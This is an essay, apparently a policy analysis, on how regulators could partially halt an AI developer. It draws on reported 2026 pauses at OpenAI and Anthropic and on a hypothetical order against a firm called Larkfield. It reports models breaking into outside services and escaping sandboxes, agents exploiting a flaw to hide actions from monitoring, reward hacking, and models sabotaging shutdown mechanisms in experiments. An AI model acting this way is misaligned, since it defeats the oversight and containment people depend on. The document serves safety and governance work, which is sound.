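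| What stops | Danger that ends | Danger that remains | Safety work that can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | More capable models; agents misbehaving during training | Theft, misuse and escape of existing models | All of it, if the order allows retraining for repairs |
| Internal use | Escapes from tests; agents attacking the company's own systems | Theft; misuse by customers | Guarding weights and monitoring customers; safety tests need an exemption |
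| Public release of a new model | Misuse of that model by customers | Theft; escapes from tests | All of it |
| Particular functions or users | One kind of misuse | Everything else | All of it |
| The whole company | New training, and use of any model the company runs | Theft; copies already outside | None, unless a caretaker takes over |

Halting training removes an immediate danger as well as a future one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training process rewards its successes, so the model may be running code and using tools throughout training.

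The fourth and most flexible option is to restrict a model without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list four such restrictions: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing some of its abilities, and prohibiting high-stakes uses. A developer can combine them to suit the threat. For example, filtering outputs would help stop a model from providing weapon designs, and limiting requests would slow the spread of false information.

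Stopping internal use is the option most likely to backfire. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An order to stop running all models inside the company could therefore shut down the systems that protect the weights.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

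OpenAI's August pause followed the July attack, in which its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services that the company did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first stopped models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then built a more restricted way to run code and checked each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It says it used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. After the pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

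On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Many Astra jobs were still waiting for secure environments in mid-August, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to those environments first. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

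That order of priorities is good evidence that a developer can stop dangerous work without stopping safety work. A developer can't separate the two completely, though, because some safety work involves running the dangerous model.

On September 20 a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to Press Trust of India, also stopped evaluating them or using them with tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and resumed training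 on October 1.

The September escape came 23 days after the August restart. The model involved may have had nothing to do with the run OpenAI restarted, and the company says it contained the incident. But the agents' escape shows that the August work left several ways out. OpenAI also restarted its cyber evaluations too soon in July. In each case the company decided for itself that it was safe to continue.

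Outside researchers have checked only part of the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

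### A cancelled release and Anthropic's pauses

On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the release protected customers but would not by itself have stopped the model from escaping during a test.

By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi, so it had resumed both training and frontier releases. The later releases don't prove that OpenAI fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

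Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of test in which its models had broken into other organisations. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether the external evaluations have resumed.

Perez notes that the same announcement disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic undid some of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing the task properly. In April, it froze the reinforcement-learning environments it used for production models. The company had disclosed neither interruption at the time. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require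 a pause like OpenAI's. The earlier interruptions may have helped make those guardrails effective, but outsiders had no way to judge whether they did.

All these pauses show that a frontier developer can stop selected work for weeks and survive. They are much weaker evidence about an enforced halt, because the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, their staff were presumably willing to help, and most of what the public knows comes from the companies' own reports. A developer that opposed a halt order might hide the work it was supposed to stop, and its engineers might resign.

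### Why the order of a shutdown matters

Perez uses a chemical plant to explain what he calls a sequenced shutdown. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control, so cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. An automatic system closes valves if a reading crosses a limit, and relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. Under US workplace law, even a court that stops work because of an imminent danger must allow people to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

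Perez also describes a railway accident that more closely resembles halting a developer. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stopped for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Everyone involved had thought the train was already safe. A regulator could make the same mistake by stopping a developer's models and then letting its security staff go home.

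AI agents complicate a shutdown because they run in several places at once. Perez lists six places to stop one: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent. Cutting the power can destroy the logs, and it doesn't reverse a payment or recall a message.

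If an agent is escaping, staff should usually block its network connections and passwords first. They can then save the logs, stop the model, cancel any tasks it has scheduled and shut down the machines. In a fast attack, they may have to stop everything immediately, even if they lose some logs.

The controls also have to be out of the agent's reach. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The tests were artificial, and Chen and colleagues found resistance in only about 16% of more realistic scenarios. Even the lower figure is too high for a regulator to rely on telling a model to stop.

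The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect because cutting the power doesn't make model weights hazardous. Weights are safer on a disconnected drive in a locked room than on a running server. The main dangers of stopping an AI system abruptly are harm to people who depend on the model and the loss of security systems that run on the same machines.

### Perez's proposals

Perez wants every company that controls one of the six places to keep a working way to stop an agent there, and to use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a joint plan before anyone deployed the agent. They would also have to check who was giving the order. In one case he cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

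He would also let an oversight agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to cut off specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, expire unless renewed and state the conditions for restarting. Without such a power, officials depend on companies' goodwill. Nobody could compel the companies that worked together against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, and one participant said members would have quit if anyone had tried.

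This power would be most useful against a developer that rents its computers and refuses to obey. It would help less against Google, which owns many of the data centres where it trains its models. Perez also discusses chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. These chips would make a halt easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the renewals could shut down hospitals' models along with dangerous ones.

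Perez proposes giving more weight to evidence from organisations that use AI. A hospital may notice a failure before the developer does, but EU law requires it to inform the developer first and the regulator afterwards. Perez would require it to inform both at once, and the regulator to give a reasoned decision by a deadline if the evidence was credible. This could produce more false alarms, but it would stop the developer from being the first to explain the failure to officials. He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right of access, because the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on contracts.

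He assumes that some stops will fail, and his last proposals are for those cases. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual switch that anyone could use. Some irreversible actions, such as large payments, would take effect only after a delay. People and institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent could alter them. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

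### A model order for Larkfield

Perez writes mainly about stopping agents in use, so an order against a developer needs further parts. Suppose that Larkfield's three weeks of missing access logs concealed the theft of its newest model's weights, which someone copied from the new cluster and is offering for sale. Meanwhile, 40 hospitals use an older Larkfield model to sort patients' messages by urgency. A statute lets the regulator halt part of the company's work.

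The order should begin by stating which duty Larkfield breached and how the regulator knows. The auditor's two findings about the access controls establish the breach, and the stolen copy is further evidence of weak security. Officials should also state what they don't know, such as whether the thief took anything else, so that a judge can compare the order with the evidence.

The order stops training on the new cluster, internal use of the newest model with internet access, and any release of that model. It leaves the hospital model and the security monitoring running. A narrow order is also easier to defend in court. Perez recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second ban with the same effect.

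Larkfield may need to retrain a model to repair it, so the order must distinguish repairs from new development. The order could limit retraining to 1% of the computing power used in the original training. This limit should cover all repairs combined, because otherwise a hundred repairs could use as much computing power as the original training.

The order then lists the duties that continue: guarding the remaining weights, monitoring use, repairing safeguards, investigating the theft and warning anyone at risk. The theft makes some of these more urgent. The thief can search the stolen model for weaknesses in private and then try them on the closely related hospital model, so Larkfield should test the hospital model against such attacks immediately. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a named person should answer for each important decision. Naming one employee for each duty in the order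 would help in the same way, because nobody could then assume that a colleague was doing it.

An outside security team would act as caretaker for the weights but would not run the company. Copying or moving the weights would require two keys, one held by the caretaker and one by Larkfield's staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it, so the caretaker should also test its power to disconnect the new cluster.

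Larkfield should pay for all this from money it set aside before the theft. Suppose its 60 security and monitoring staff cost $500,000 each a year. For 90 days they would cost

60 × $500,000 × 90/365 ≈ $7.4 million

OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. On that basis, if running the hospital model cost another $10 million, monitoring it might add $2 million. With $3 million for the caretaker, the total would be about $22 million. The state should refund the caretaker's cost if the order turns out to be a mistake.

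Before anyone shuts down a machine, Larkfield must turn off automatic deletion and give the caretaker copies of the logs and the agents' recorded reasoning. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require developers to preserve the weights and activity data of a system they were ordered to stop. Larkfield should keep one sealed copy of the stolen model so that defenders, and not only the thief, can study it.

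The hospitals keep their service, but each has two weeks to show that its nurses can sort urgent messages without it. If Larkfield finds that the hospital model has a dangerous weakness, it should first require a nurse to approve every decision the model makes. It should withdraw the model only if that isn't enough, and give the hospitals 72 hours' notice unless patients are in immediate danger.

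The order expires after 30 days, with a hearing in the first week. OpenAI's two pauses of about two weeks suggest that a company can do a lot of security work in that time. To extend the order, the regulator must prove that the danger remains. It should also lift the order on any part of Larkfield's work that has become safe.

### When work may restart

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a useful model for restarting halted AI work. The US aviation regulator grounded the plane in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the order in November 2020. According to Perez, the regulator set no return date in advance. Each aircraft had to receive new software and the required repairs before it flew again, and pilots needed new training.

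Larkfield should likewise restart when it has fixed the fault. An outside team would use a single employee's account to try to copy the weights from every cluster, and the regulator would decide whether Larkfield had passed. The test shouldn't require Larkfield to recover the stolen copy, because it may never be able to, and the halt would then become a permanent punishment.

Larkfield also wants to give agents internet access again, so the team must test whether they can escape their sandbox. Passing a few tests proves little. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest escape rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

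(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 30 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 10%. After 300 it could be about 1%, and 700 agents with a 1% chance each would produce seven escapes on average. Real attempts aren't fully independent either, because agents can share what they learn.

Larkfield should therefore restart with a small run and watch it closely. After the June alert, OpenAI's staff let the test continue. Since August, the company has expected staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, Help Net Security reports. The new rule makes stopping the default, which is much better when nobody yet understands what the agents are doing.

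### Evasion, bad managers and lost pressure

A partial halt is easier to evade than a complete one. If Larkfield may not run any models, an inspector can treat every busy chip as suspicious, but if repairs are allowed, Larkfield can describe training a stronger model as safety research, and sometimes the same work is both. The limit on computing power helps, as do the cloud company's records and protection for employees who report cheating. A regulator with few inspectors may still do better with a cruder order, such as disconnecting the new cluster, even though this delays some repairs.

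A partial halt also leaves in place the managers who let the theft happen, so the order takes away their sole control of the weights and their power to decide when to restart. That works if they are careless but honest. If they hide records or restart work in secret, the regulator should ask a court to appoint a receiver.

Some critics will fear that a partial halt relieves the pressure for stronger action. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work but that "neither is stopping". A company can announce a pause, look responsible and return to full speed before legislators act. An enforced order makes that harder, because the regulator publishes its findings and decides whether the company has passed the restart test. The order also gives legislators a record to use if the same company fails again.

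A partial halt suits a fault that someone can identify and repair, such as weak access controls or an insecure sandbox. The critics are right, though, if the problem is that nobody knows how to control the next generation of models. In that case, no repair at Larkfield would make it safe to train one. Its rivals would face the same problem, so the remedy would have to be a limit on training that applied to them too.
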